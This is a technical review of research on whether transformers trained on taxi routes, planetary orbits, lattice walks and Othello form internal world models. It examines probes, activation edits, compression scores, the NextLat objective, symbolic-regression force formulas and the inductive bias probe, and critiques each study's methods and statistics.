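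Still, independent evidence suggests that shortest paths teach a model less of a map than random walks do. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained small transformers on walks through 4 × 4 grids. The points had new names in each sequence, so the model had to infer each grid from the walk. A model trained on random walks developed internal coordinates. From the eighth of its 12 layers onwards, it could complete loops perfectly even after the researchers erased its internal record of past directions. A model trained to find shortest paths depended on its record of past directions through all its layers. It performed its own task perfectly but solved only 3.6% of the edge-to-edge routes on a 5 × 5 grid.

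### Looking inside the random-walk model

Beckmann and colleagues averaged the released random-walk model's activations over many visits to each intersection. Subtracting the overall average gave each intersection its own direction in the network's 1,600-dimensional activations. On new routes, the closest direction identified the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

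In most of Balogh and Jelasity's chess models, the board position that a probe extracted had no causal effect on the next move. To test whether the taxi model uses its position signal, Beckmann and colleagues edited the activations. They subtracted the direction for the taxi's real position and added the direction for another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then made the move that would reach the destination from the new position. Adding the directions for random intersections produced that move in only 8%.

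To test for streets, the researchers also fitted a linear function for each compass direction, from the model's activations to the intersection that a turn in that direction would reach. On intersections left out of the fitting, these functions identified the right one among 4,516 candidates 89.2% of the time. The network also encodes the bearing of the destination. When they removed this signal, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but on the longest trips the share that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%.

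The model's errors seem to come from how it stores position. Most of the variation among the 4,516 intersection directions lies in 244 dimensions, so the directions overlap, which is called *superposition*. If the signal for the taxi's true intersection weakens, the signal for an overlapping intersection can become the strongest and lead the model to favour a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. Many such mix-ups don't lead to illegal turns, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions.

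The signal weakens most when the model has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. Such positions make up only 0.1% of those in the training data but 5.4% of those in the map-drawing test, which uses pairs of points a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. They account for 57% of the cases in which the model leaves the street map. Repeated detours also lead the model into similar positions.

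The compression test turns out to be sensitive to the same problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 94 failing pairs of histories, and in every one the network encoded the correct intersection at the end of both. They then kept 60 pairs of 12-move histories fixed and changed only the destination:

| Moves to the destination | Median length of continuation | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Compression |
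|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.933 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

The compression score seems largely to reflect how often the model goes wrong later in the trip. Moving the destination would not lower the score so much if compression measured only whether the model treats two routes to the same corner as equivalent. The length of the continuation does not explain the drop, since it barely changes between the last two rows. The score can also be too high. Early in the training of a smaller model, compression was 0.404 although fewer than 2% of its test routes stayed on the street map, because the model produced the same wrong continuations after both routes to the same corner.

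As a final check, the researchers added the correct position signal after every move. The share of routes that stayed on the map rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, the share of successful detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691. These gains support their explanation, but many failures remain. The added signal may have been too weak to correct every error, or some failures may have other causes.

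MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) summarised the original study as showing that a model could give near-perfect directions "without having formed an accurate internal map of the city". This now looks wrong for the random-walk model, but it may well be right for the models trained on efficient routes. The averaging method identified only 12.7% of intersections reliably in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy one. A trained probe read the shortest-path model's position with 92.3% accuracy, but edits based on that probe produced the intended move only 20.5% of the time.

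This approach, like a probe for force, requires the experimenter to know the answer in advance. Beckmann and colleagues had to know the taxi's true intersection at every step to compute the averages, and they used the real street map to fit and check the connections. The methods of Vafa and colleagues also depend on the true map, even to draw the false map. The same group's later inductive bias probe, which extends the idea of compression and distinction to continuous states such as those of planets, also requires the experimenter to specify the states.

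### Do new training objectives repair the map?

An ordinary transformer can look back at all the earlier turns when it predicts the next one, so nothing forces it to keep a compact record of its position. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a training objective that forces it to keep one. The method, NextLat, trains a small extra network to predict the transformer's next *hidden state* (the activations of its final layer) from only the current hidden state and the next token. Meanwhile, the transformer learns to produce hidden states that make this prediction possible. After training, it can generate routes without the extra network.

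Teoh and colleagues prove that if a model meets both objectives perfectly, its hidden state contains everything in the history that matters for predicting the future. This holds because the hidden state gives the probabilities of the next token and, together with that token, determines the next hidden state. That state gives the probabilities of the following token, and so on. Perfect next-token prediction alone does not guarantee that the hidden state contains all this information. The theorem covers only the ideal case, so it does not show how close a real training run will come.

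The researchers trained four models on the random-walk data. Two of the alternatives predict several future tokens rather than a hidden state:

| Training objective | Valid routes | Compression | Valid routes with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several tokens, separately | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Several tokens, jointly | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

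All four models scored 100% on legal next turns. NextLat has the best or joint best result in every column, and its redrawn map has fewer false streets, most of them short. But a higher compression score does not always come with better performance on detours here. Joint prediction has half the compression score of next-token training but does slightly better on detours.

These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2024. Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data instead of one, used a narrower network with 48 layers, and limited the test to trips of at most 50 moves. The ordinary next-token model scored 0.65 under these conditions, so much of the apparent improvement over 0.50 has nothing to do with NextLat. Beckmann and colleagues later put the models through the original tests:

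| Model | Compression | Successful detours | Street connections a probe could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original random-walk model | 0.524 | 63.1% | 89.2% |
| Narrower model, next token | 0.523 | 77.5% | 81.9% |
| Narrower model, NextLat | 0.556 | 78.5% | 94.8% |

On the harder trips, NextLat raises the compression score by only 0.03 and the detour score by one percentage point. Most of the improvement in detours came with the narrower network and longer training. NextLat's clearest effect is inside the network, where a probe could read many more of the street connections. In the map-drawing test, the strongest position signal was wrong at 0.24% of steps, compared with 0.56% for the same network trained on next tokens alone.

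Writing out intermediate steps is another possible remedy. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) adapts the compression and distinction measures to the activity of individual neurons, and reports average scores close to 1 for transformers that write such steps while tracking a changing state. However, those tasks are much smaller than navigating Manhattan, and the neuron-based scores do not test whether a long continuation stays legal, which is where the taxi models fail.

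## Can a transformer predict orbits without Newton's law?

A year after the taxi study, Keyon Vafa and a partly different team asked a similar question about planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted them almost perfectly, then trained it on a small number of examples to predict gravitational force. Its force predictions were poor, and the formulas fitted to them looked nothing like Newton's law. The poor force predictions are a solid result, but the paper's further claim that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample of solar systems is much more doubtful.

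### Ten million solar systems

Each training sequence describes one star and its planets, with properties drawn at random:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Planets per star | 1 to 10 |
| Semi-major axis | 0.3 to 42 AU |
| Star's mass | 0.5 to 5 solar masses |
| Planet's mass | 0.0000001 to 0.001 solar masses, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale |
| Eccentricity | mostly low, following a distribution fitted to known planets of other stars |

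The simulator ignores the planets' pull on one another. It records the x and y coordinates of the star and each planet at regular intervals and combines them into a sequence of 1,000 positions. The interval is six months in half of the sequences and one week in the other half, and a special token at the start of each sequence indicates which interval it uses. The training set has 10 million sequences, or 20 billion tokens.

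The network has 109 million weights in 12 layers, and it predicts each coordinate as one of the 7,000 bins described earlier. Vafa and colleagues also tried continuous coordinates, but the bins worked better. Training took 25 passes through the data on eight H100 processors.

On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. The researchers also had it continue 200 new sequences, feeding its own predictions back in, and compared it with two simple rules. The paper doesn't give a unit for the errors, but they fit planets at these distances only if 50 AU counts as 1. On that reading, the typical errors (the square roots of the published mean squared errors) are:

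| Method | 1 step ahead | 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the orbit's average position | 13.7 AU | 18.6 AU |
| Repeat the previous position | 0.54 AU | 10 AU |
| Transformer | 0.007 AU | 0.31 AU |

The transformer's typical error one step ahead is about half the width of a bin, so it could hardly do better with this tokenisation. The error at 100 steps is less certain. The paper's margin of error there is almost as large as the mean squared error, so a few badly predicted sequences probably account for most of the error.

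### Prediction without forces

A predictor doesn't need forces to do this well, and neither does the program that made the data. According to the paper's appendix, the program finds each planet's position by solving Kepler's equation, which relates the time t since the planet's closest approach to an angle E:

2πt/T = E − e sin E

Here T is the period and e the eccentricity. With the star at the origin and the x axis along the ellipse's longest diameter, the planet is then at

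x = a(cos E − e), y = a√(1 − e²) sin E

The star's mass matters only because it helps set the period. A network that copied this program exactly would predict every orbit without computing a force.

Such a network would still have enough information to calculate the planet's acceleration. Kepler's third law gives GM from the semi-major axis and the period, and dividing by r² gives the acceleration. Vafa and colleagues therefore test whether the network can learn force from a few examples, rather than whether it already computes force. They reason that a network that organises orbits by their true state should learn force easily, because force is a simple function of that state. Their more general inductive bias probe applies the same reasoning to many artificial functions of the state, and the network did badly on that too.

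### Forces in our own Solar System

In the simpler of the two force tests, the researchers fine-tuned the network on the orbits of the Sun's eight planets. They gave it the true force vector at a random 1% of positions, which is at most ten per planet, and had it predict the rest. They divided the forces in each sequence by the largest one.

This scaling makes the task much easier. Both masses cancel, and the correct answer is an arrow pointing at the Sun with length (r_min/r)², where r_min is the planet's smallest distance from the Sun in the sequence. For the Earth, whose orbit is nearly circular, the length is always close to 1. The network still predicted the arrows poorly, although the paper shows this only in diagrams and gives no error figure.

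For comparison, the researchers built an oracle, a model that receives the true state. To predict a force, it finds the two labelled points with the most similar states and averages their forces. This crude rule worked well, so the few labels were enough for a model given the true state.

*The Observer Effect in World Models* repeated the experiment and also got poor force predictions from the fine-tuned network. For the inner planets, the predicted and true forces were almost uncorrelated. For Jupiter, the correlation was about −0.9, which the paper interprets as a force pointing away from the Sun. It attributes the poor predictions to fine-tuning, which it says damaged a network that had encoded the force well. Two groups have now found poor force predictions, and unknown masses cannot explain them because the scaling removes the masses.

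### Five samples and five formulas

The second test was larger and aimed to recover a readable law. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict the force's magnitude, this time without rescaling it for each system, so the magnitude still depended on both masses. They trained it on 9,000 systems of one star and one planet and tested it on another 1,000. They then ran PySR on the network's predictions, giving PySR the true values of the planet's mass m₁, the star's mass m₂ and the distance r.

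PySR could use addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, exponentials and inverses. Newton's law needs only multiplication and an inverse, so PySR could have found it. The researchers ran the search on five random samples of 1,000 test points each, which they call galaxies. The right-hand column describes what each formula does over the simulator's range of masses, assuming PySR received the masses in solar masses.

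| Galaxy | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) | apart from the oscillating sine term, grows with distance and shrinks as the star gets heavier |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | constant to within one part in 100,000 |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | jumps erratically between 0.54 and 1 as the planet's mass changes |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | jumps erratically between −1 and 1, though a magnitude cannot be negative |
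| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | oscillates between 0.54 and 1 as the star's mass changes |

With the oracle's predictions in place of the network's, the same search found m₁m₂/r² in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer "extrapolates as if it constructs different laws for each sample", and describe what it learned as piecemeal heuristics rather than one universal law. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

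The five formulas don't support the idea that the network learned five laws. The same fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and according to the appendix each galaxy is a random sample of points from one test set. The samples therefore differ only by chance, and the network receives no information about which sample a point will end up in. If the network's predictions followed any short formula in m₁, m₂ and r, the search should have found roughly the same one each time, as it did for the oracle.

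The formulas suggest that the search found nothing to fit. The one for galaxy 2 is equivalent to a constant. In galaxies 3 and 4, a tiny change in the planet's mass changes the result unpredictably, so the formula works much like a random number generator with the mass as its seed. A search program can use such expressions to match some of the noise in 1,000 points. It is fair to conclude that no short law describes these predictions, which still counts against the network but doesn't show which heuristics it uses.

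The paper doesn't report how well any of the formulas fits. The researchers could have settled the matter by testing each galaxy's formula on the other four samples and comparing its error with that of a constant. Unlike a formula fitted to noise, a real local law would predict new points from the same sample more accurately than the constant.

### The planet's missing mass

The second test also depends on the planet's mass, which can't be recovered from its path. The force is proportional to this mass, which varies by a factor of 10,000 between systems. As with the light moons that Lemos and colleagues tried to weigh, the planet's mass could show up only in the star's recoil. Vafa and colleagues rightly treat that recoil as negligible, since a typical planet in these simulations would move its star by less than a hundredth of a bin.

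The researchers dealt with this by adding two labelled points from each test sequence to the fine-tuning data. In principle, even one would be enough. Both masses stay constant along an orbit, so if the force is F₀ at distance r₀, then at any other distance it is

F = F₀(r₀/r)²

A learner that applied this rule would never need the planet's mass.

A fine-tuned network has no access to the label when it makes a prediction, so fine-tuning has to store the right scale for each of 1,000 test orbits in the weights, alongside everything the network learns from the other 9,000 systems. The test therefore partly measures memorisation, and a network that has learned the inverse-square law could still fail it.

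The test can recover Newton's law from the oracle, but the oracle's input is the full state, including both masses. Its success therefore doesn't show that any learner could pass the test from positions alone.

The oracle may also have had an even easier task, because the researchers scored predictions only at the 5,000 test points whose states were closest to states in the training set. Many of those points probably lie beside one of the two labelled points on the same orbit, where the force is almost identical. An oracle that averages its nearest neighbours would then be nearly copying the answers. It contains only a table of examples and no law of gravitation, yet symbolic regression still extracts Newton's law from it. Recovering the correct formula from the transformer's predictions would therefore not have shown how the network computes forces.

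The missing mass does not explain the particular formulas, however. A network that had learned Newton's law but had no information about the planet's mass would do best by using an average mass, so its predictions would be proportional to m₂/r². Symbolic regression should have found that formula, which lacks m₁ but is otherwise correct, yet none of the five resembles it. *The Observer Effect in World Models* extracted a formula from the network before fine-tuning that does contain a 1/r² term, and it too lacks the planet's mass.

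The wide range of forces may also explain some of the failure. The simulator's masses and distances allow the force to vary by a factor of about 2 billion between systems, even if every orbit is circular. Fine-tuning minimised the mean squared error, so the few strongest forces dominated the penalty. An error of a thousandth of the strongest possible force would be almost 900 times the force on a planet of middling mass and distance. Errors on most planets therefore barely affected the penalty, but the formula search then had to work largely with those planets. Lemos and colleagues avoided this problem by putting forces, masses and distances on logarithmic scales. Repeating the test with the logarithm of the force would show how much of the failure comes from the range of forces.

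Testing acceleration rather than force would avoid the problem of the missing mass. Liu and colleagues, who attribute the network's failure to tokenisation and long context, in effect do this. In their simulated orbits GM always equals 1, and the force they look for is 1/r² directed at the star. This test is simpler, but it cannot show whether a network has learned how force depends on either mass.

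### Two bodies of similar mass

Vafa and colleagues also tried a variant in which the masses could in principle be inferred from the data. They trained a new transformer on 10 million two-body systems, with each body having a mass between 0.0001 and 0.01 solar masses. They measured positions from the centre of mass, the balance point that both bodies orbit.

The heavier body stays closer to the center of mass, and the ratio of the two bodies' distances from it gives the ratio of their masses. The period and the separation give the total mass through Kepler's third law. A network given enough of the orbit can therefore infer both masses without force labels.

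The results on the inductive bias probe were nearly the same as before. The researchers then made the probe easier by giving the network two labelled points from every sequence and asking it to fill in the rest of the same sequence. It still did poorly, and symbolic regression on its predicted force magnitudes gave

F ∝ m₁/e^r

This formula is much closer to a force law than the five from the main experiment, though the paper calls it nonsensical. Its force is proportional to one of the masses and weakens with distance, but it omits the other mass and weakens far too quickly at long range. Under Newton's law, doubling the distance reduces the force by a factor of 4. The formula's force falls by a factor of 2.7 between 1 and 2 AU, and by a factor of about 22,000 between 10 and 20 AU. One might expect roughly this pattern if the strong forces at short distances dominated both the fine-tuning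 and the search.

The variant weakens the missing mass as an explanation for the failure, but the problem of scale remains because the forces still vary by a factor of about 200 million.

Christou and colleagues later trained a similar transformer on 100,000 systems with almost the same range of masses, and tested it with more labels. They supplied 25 force vectors for each of 16 orbits, based on the eight planets at both time intervals, and kept 424 per orbit for testing. In some comparisons, the network learned forces better if its pre-training had also taught it how its internal representation of a planet should change from one time step to the next. So even with the same labels and fine-tuning, what a network learns about force in such a test depends on how it was pre-trained. They also found that a more accurate physical readout does not automatically make long predictions more reliable,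 so accuracy in either forces or predictions does not guarantee accuracy in the other.

### Three language models from 2025

Newton's law appears many times in a language model's training data, so the question is whether the model uses the law where it applies. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of this in mid-2025 on three leading models of the time: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three are now several generations old.

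The researchers could not fine-tune these models, so they put the data in the prompt. For each of five simulated systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet, with its star at the origin, and the magnitude of the force at 10 of them. It had to fill in the other 440 magnitudes. The prompt addressed the model as a physics expert but called the magnitudes "outcomes" and did not mention force or give any masses.

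In the paper's example, a model that treated the outcomes as gravitational forces could fill in the whole list from a single label. At one labelled point the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01), so r² is about 728, and the outcome is 0.0000291. At the last point the planet is at (−20.28, −15.66), so r² is about 657, and the inverse-square law gives 0.0000291 × 728/657, or about 0.0000322.

The researchers describe most of the models' answers as poor. In the July 2025 version of the paper, Vafa and colleagues report the formulas that symbolic regression found for each model's answers:

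| Model | Formula |
|---|---|
| o3 | F ∝ m₁ |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | F ∝ m₁ |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | F ∝ 1/(m₂ − 0.50) |

None of these formulas includes distance, but they are weak evidence of how the models reached their answers. The prompts gave the forces but not m₁ or m₂, so any link between the models' answers and the masses must come from those forces. The search also covered only five systems, so it had five values of each mass, and many wrong formulas can fit five values.

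The choice of systems also made the effect of distance hard to detect. In three of the five, the paper's graphs show the true force changing by only about a tenth or less over the sequence, while the force in the strongest system was roughly 15 times that in the weakest. A model that repeated the average of its ten labels would have come close to the true force in those three systems. Symbolic regression on such answers would mostly fit the differences between systems, which a formula like F ∝ m₁ could describe without including distance.

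## How do you measure what a model assumes when it extrapolates?

Gravitational force is only one function of a planet's state, and a network might predict it badly for reasons specific to force, such as the planet's hidden mass or the enormous range of values. Vafa and colleagues therefore also used a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*, in which they fine-tune a network on many small made-up tasks and check whether its extrapolations follow a given set of states. The orbit transformer did poorly on this test, but how much we can conclude from that depends on several choices the experimenter makes, some of which change the scores a great deal.

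### Why a learner has to assume something

The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert published in 1996, motivates the probe. Loosely, the theorem is that no learning algorithm does better than any other when averaged over all possible functions. Suppose there are four inputs, each with an output of 0 or 1, and a learner has seen two of the outputs. There are four ways to fill in the other two. If all four are equally likely, every rule for filling them in gets one of the two right on average. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency towards certain functions, and the learner can beat chance only if those functions resemble the ones that actually occur.

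A world model rules out most functions. Write φ(x) for the state that input x leads to. A task, which assigns an output y to every input, is *consistent* with the states if the output depends on nothing else:

y = g(φ(x)) for some function g

If the four inputs fall into two states, only 4 of the 16 possible tasks are consistent with those states. The probe draws consistent tasks at random, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the network on a few labelled examples of each, and records what the copies predict for other inputs. It measures which inputs get similar predictions rather than how accurate the predictions are, because a few labels usually leave several consistent answers possible.

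*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) proposed connecting probes with inductive bias before the orbit experiments, for the representations inside language models.

### Two scores for a finite set of states

Take a walker on a line with two positions, who starts at position 1 and can move left, move right or stay. The inputs are four short walks:

| Walk | Moves | Final position | Length |
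|---|---|---|---|
| a | stay | 1 | 1 |
| b | right, left | 1 | 2 |
| c | right | 2 | 1 |
| d | stay, right | 2 | 2 |

The state is the walk's final position. Each task assigns random labels to positions 1 and 2, so there are four equally likely tasks. The learner is given the labels of walks a and d and has to predict those of b and c. The next table shows the outputs for a, b, c and d, in that order, under three possible rules. The column headings give the labels of positions 1 and 2.

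| Learner's rule | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same position, same output | 0000 | 0011 | 1100 | 1111 | 1 | 1 |
| Same length, same output | 0000 | 0101 | 1010 | 1111 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always 0 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 | 1 | 0 |

The first two learners fit every label they have seen and differ only in how they extrapolate. *R-IB*, the inductive bias towards respecting state, measures how often inputs in the same state get the same output. *D-IB*, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, measures how often inputs in different states get different outputs. Vafa and colleagues scale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For labels drawn by tossing a fair coin, these formulas do that:

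R-IB = 2 × (share of same-state pairs with equal outputs) − 1

D-IB = 2 × (share of different-state pairs with unequal outputs)

D-IB includes a factor of 2 because two states get the same random label half the time, so even a perfect learner gives them different outputs in only half the tasks.

Both scores are needed. The learner that always outputs 0 has a perfect R-IB even though it ignores its input. A learner that memorised the labels of a and d and tossed a coin for b and c would have the opposite scores, with an average R-IB of 0 and D-IB of 1.

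### Walks on a longer line

Vafa and colleagues ran this test on lines of two to five positions, which they call lattices. They compared five kinds of network: two recurrent networks (RNN and LSTM), which carry a running summary from one item of a sequence to the next; two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2), which update such a summary differently; and a transformer. Each network first learned to predict the next move in random walks of 100 moves, and on the five-position line its top prediction was always a legal move. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 100 tasks with 100 labelled examples each. For comparison, they also trained networks on the same tasks starting from random weights.

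| Five positions | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, pre-trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Transformer | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Mamba | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Scores were high on the shortest lines and fell as positions were added. The transformer consistently did worst. By the formula above, its R-IB of 0.48 means that it gave the same output to two walks ending at the same position about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

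This is a fairly clear failure. With 100 labels and only five positions, each position has many labelled examples, so a learner that sorted walks by final position would score close to 1 on both measures. Pre-training helped every network respect position, but much less than one might expect from their perfect record on legal moves.

The transformer may score low because it can look back at every earlier move, so, as with the taxi routes, it doesn't need to keep a compact record of the walker's position. A recurrent network has to carry that position forward in its summary to keep predicting correctly.

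### Grouping states by their legal next moves

If these networks don't extrapolate by state, they may extrapolate by groups of states that have the same legal next moves, as Vafa and colleagues suggest. On the five-position line, positions 2, 3 and 4 would form one group because all three moves are legal there, whereas the walker can't move left from position 1 or right from position 5. In Othello, where the state is the whole 8 × 8 board, many different boards allow the same moves.

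To test this, the researchers computed D-IB separately for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and for pairs with different legal moves:

| | Line, same moves | Line, different moves | Othello, same moves | Othello, different moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
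| Mamba-2 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Every network is worse at telling apart states that allow the same moves than states that allow different moves. The researchers also fine-tuned networks to output the Othello board itself. Even when the predicted board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

However, states with the same legal moves also tend to be alike in other ways. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 are on average 1.3 steps apart, while pairs with different legal moves are on average 2.3 steps apart. A network that gave similar outputs to nearby positions would produce the same gap. Comparing only pairs of neighbouring positions, such as the pair 1 and 2 with the pair 2 and 3, would separate the two explanations. Grouping by legal moves can't explain any drop in scores when the line grows from two positions to three, because on lines that short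 every position has its own set of legal moves.

### Do the scores predict performance on new tasks?

Vafa and colleagues argue that the probe has practical value because networks that score well on it are also better at learning useful new tasks. They fine-tuned the Othello networks on three simple functions of the board: which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and which colour has more discs along the edges. They computed the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) for each network and compared it with accuracy on these tasks, finding correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96.

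These correlations are unsigned. Recomputing them from the published scores of all ten networks (five architectures, each untrained and pre-trained) gives almost exactly the same sizes, but all three are negative, so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse on the new tasks. The figures in the July 2025 version of the paper, from networks trained on less data, also give negative correlations.

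The untrained RNN accounts for much of this. Its outputs are close to random, so its D-IB is 0.990, and dividing by 0.010 gives it a ratio of about 23. No other network has a ratio above 5. Leaving out the untrained RNN weakens the correlation on the edge task to about −0.4. R-IB alone is a better guide to accuracy, with correlations of about 0.53, 0.59 and 0.77 across the ten networks.

The transformer shows the problem most clearly:

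| Othello transformer | Untrained | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| R-IB | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| D-IB | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy: more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Accuracy: top or bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Accuracy: edges | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Going by the probe, pre-training did the transformer no good. Yet the pre-trained transformer learned all three functions of the board much better.

One likely reason is that the probe gives each board its own random label, so the labels of two boards that differ by a single disc are as unrelated as those of any other two. A network that represents the board square by square will tend to give such boards similar outputs, which helps it count discs but lowers D-IB. The probe's Othello inputs probably make this worse, because they are all ten-move openings that play the same moves in different orders, and the resulting boards closely resemble one another. The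 researchers chose these openings so that a network could not pass just by identifying which moves had been played.

### How the number of labels changes the scores

The Othello scores also depend on how many labelled examples each task has. Vafa and colleagues varied this number while keeping fine-tuning at 100 steps:

| Labelled examples | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, R-IB | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
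| Transformer, D-IB | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| RNN, R-IB | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| RNN, D-IB | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

All five architectures follow this pattern. As the number of labels rises from 10 to 500, the transformer goes from respecting boards well but hardly distinguishing them to nearly the reverse, even though the pre-trained network doesn't change.

With 10 labels, most boards have no labelled example, so even a learner that knew the board perfectly would have to fall back on some default. If it chose the more common label, it would give different boards the same output and D-IB would drop. With 500 random labels, a network has to memorise a lot of arbitrary detail, and it may do so using features such as move order, which would separate games that led to the same board. An Othello score therefore means little without the score of an oracle given the same labels.

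The number of fine-tuning steps affects the transformer less than the RNN. Between 50 and 500 steps, the transformer's R-IB stays at about 0.71 and its D-IB rises from 0.62 to 0.63, while the RNN's R-IB falls from 0.67 to 0.55.

### Planets and the 45-degree line

A planet's state is a set of continuous quantities, so two inputs almost never share exactly the same state. The general version of the probe therefore asks how similar the network's predictions are for two inputs, across many tasks, and compares this with the similarity of an oracle's predictions. Write m_D(x) for the prediction that the network makes for input x after fine-tuning on dataset D. The *extrapolative predictability* of two inputs is

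I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −min over h of the average, over datasets D, of loss(h(m_D(xᵢ)), m_D(xⱼ))

The function h, chosen from a family the experimenter allows, is used to predict one output from the other. In the orbit experiment, h is the identity and the loss is the squared error, so I is the negative of the mean squared difference between the two predictions.

The oracle fits each dataset's labels with the best function of the true state from a permitted class. The experimenter sorts pairs of inputs into bins by how similar the oracle's predictions are for the two inputs, then plots the average similarity of the network's predictions in each bin against the oracle's. The points fall on the 45-degree line if the network extrapolates like the oracle. If the network's predictions don't depend on the state, their average similarity is the same in every bin because it is unrelated to the oracle's.

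For orbits, the state was six numbers, enough to specify the relative position, relative velocity and masses of two bodies in a plane. Each of the 100 synthetic datasets used a randomly chosen linear function of these numbers and gave its value at one point in each of 100 sequences. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the orbit transformer on each dataset and compared the copies' predictions for 2,000 new inputs, grouped into 20 bins. The points lay far from the 45-degree line, whether the oracle was a linear function or a small neural network. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

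The tasks are easy for the linear oracle, which has only six weights to find, perhaps with a constant, and 100 labels to find them with. The transformer has 768 activations in each layer, so if they vary independently, infinitely many linear readouts of a layer fit all 100 labels exactly. Fine-tuning picks one of these fits, and nothing in the labels favours one that follows the state. A network could therefore produce a poor curve even if it encodes the state accurately, because it also encodes other features that are easier to use. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* describes this problem in language models, where fine-tuning can fail to bring out a feature that a probe can decode if another feature is easier to extract.

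The choice of state variables matters more in the orbit probe than in the finite version. R-IB and D-IB depend only on whether two states are equal, so renaming the states changes nothing. Vafa and colleagues count this as an advantage over linear probes, whose results on Othello depend on whether the researcher labels discs by colour or by whose turn it is. The orbit probe's tasks are linear functions of position and velocity, and these are not linear in the size, shape and orientation of an orbit. A network that stored those quantities, the star's mass and the planet's place on the ellipse would have all the information about the planet's motion, but it might still do poorly on the tasks because they are simple only in terms of position and velocity. The orbit probe therefore tests for a bias toward one way of writing the state.

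The units also affect how to interpret a failure. With distances in AU and masses in solar masses, a planet's mass of at most 0.001 would hardly affect the outputs, and the tasks would mostly concern positions and velocities. A failure would be surprising, because the current position is in the input. If the researchers instead rescaled all six numbers to a similar spread, the planet's mass would affect the outputs as much as its position, and the network cannot infer that mass from the orbit.

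Hidden masses can't be the whole explanation. In the variant with two bodies of similar mass, the paths reveal both masses. The masses also add only a constant to a linear function along any one orbit, so the two labels per orbit in the easier version of the probe should have helped determine that constant. The points stayed away from the line in both versions.

In both versions of the curve, a network that followed the state perfectly would still miss the 45-degree line if its predictions were each half as far from the average as the oracle's. Its points would lie on a straight line with a different slope. Rescaling the network's predictions to the oracle's spread before plotting would correct this. Allowing h to stretch outputs would not, because the two predictions it compares would both have shrunk.

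### What the probe adds to tests of fixed outputs

The compression and distinction tests that Vafa and colleagues applied to taxi routes are closely related to R-IB and D-IB, but they don't change the network's weights and evaluate it only on its original training task. A failure on that task can be quite definite. When Balogh and Jelasity's chess adversary gets the model to make an illegal move after a legal game, the error doesn't depend on any choice of labels or fine-tuning steps.

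Such tests reveal little when the training task doesn't require the knowledge in question. An adversary would find no errors in a network that predicted orbits by solving Kepler's equation. The inductive bias probe can distinguish such a network from one that computes forces if the two adapt differently to new tasks. It is also closer to how people use pre-trained networks, since they often fine-tune them for other tasks.

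The probe measures a network and a fine-tuning procedure together. A curve near the 45-degree line would be good evidence that this combination extrapolates using the chosen state. A curve far from the line could mean that the network lacks the state, that it has the state but other features are easier to use, or that fine-tuning damaged its representation of the state.

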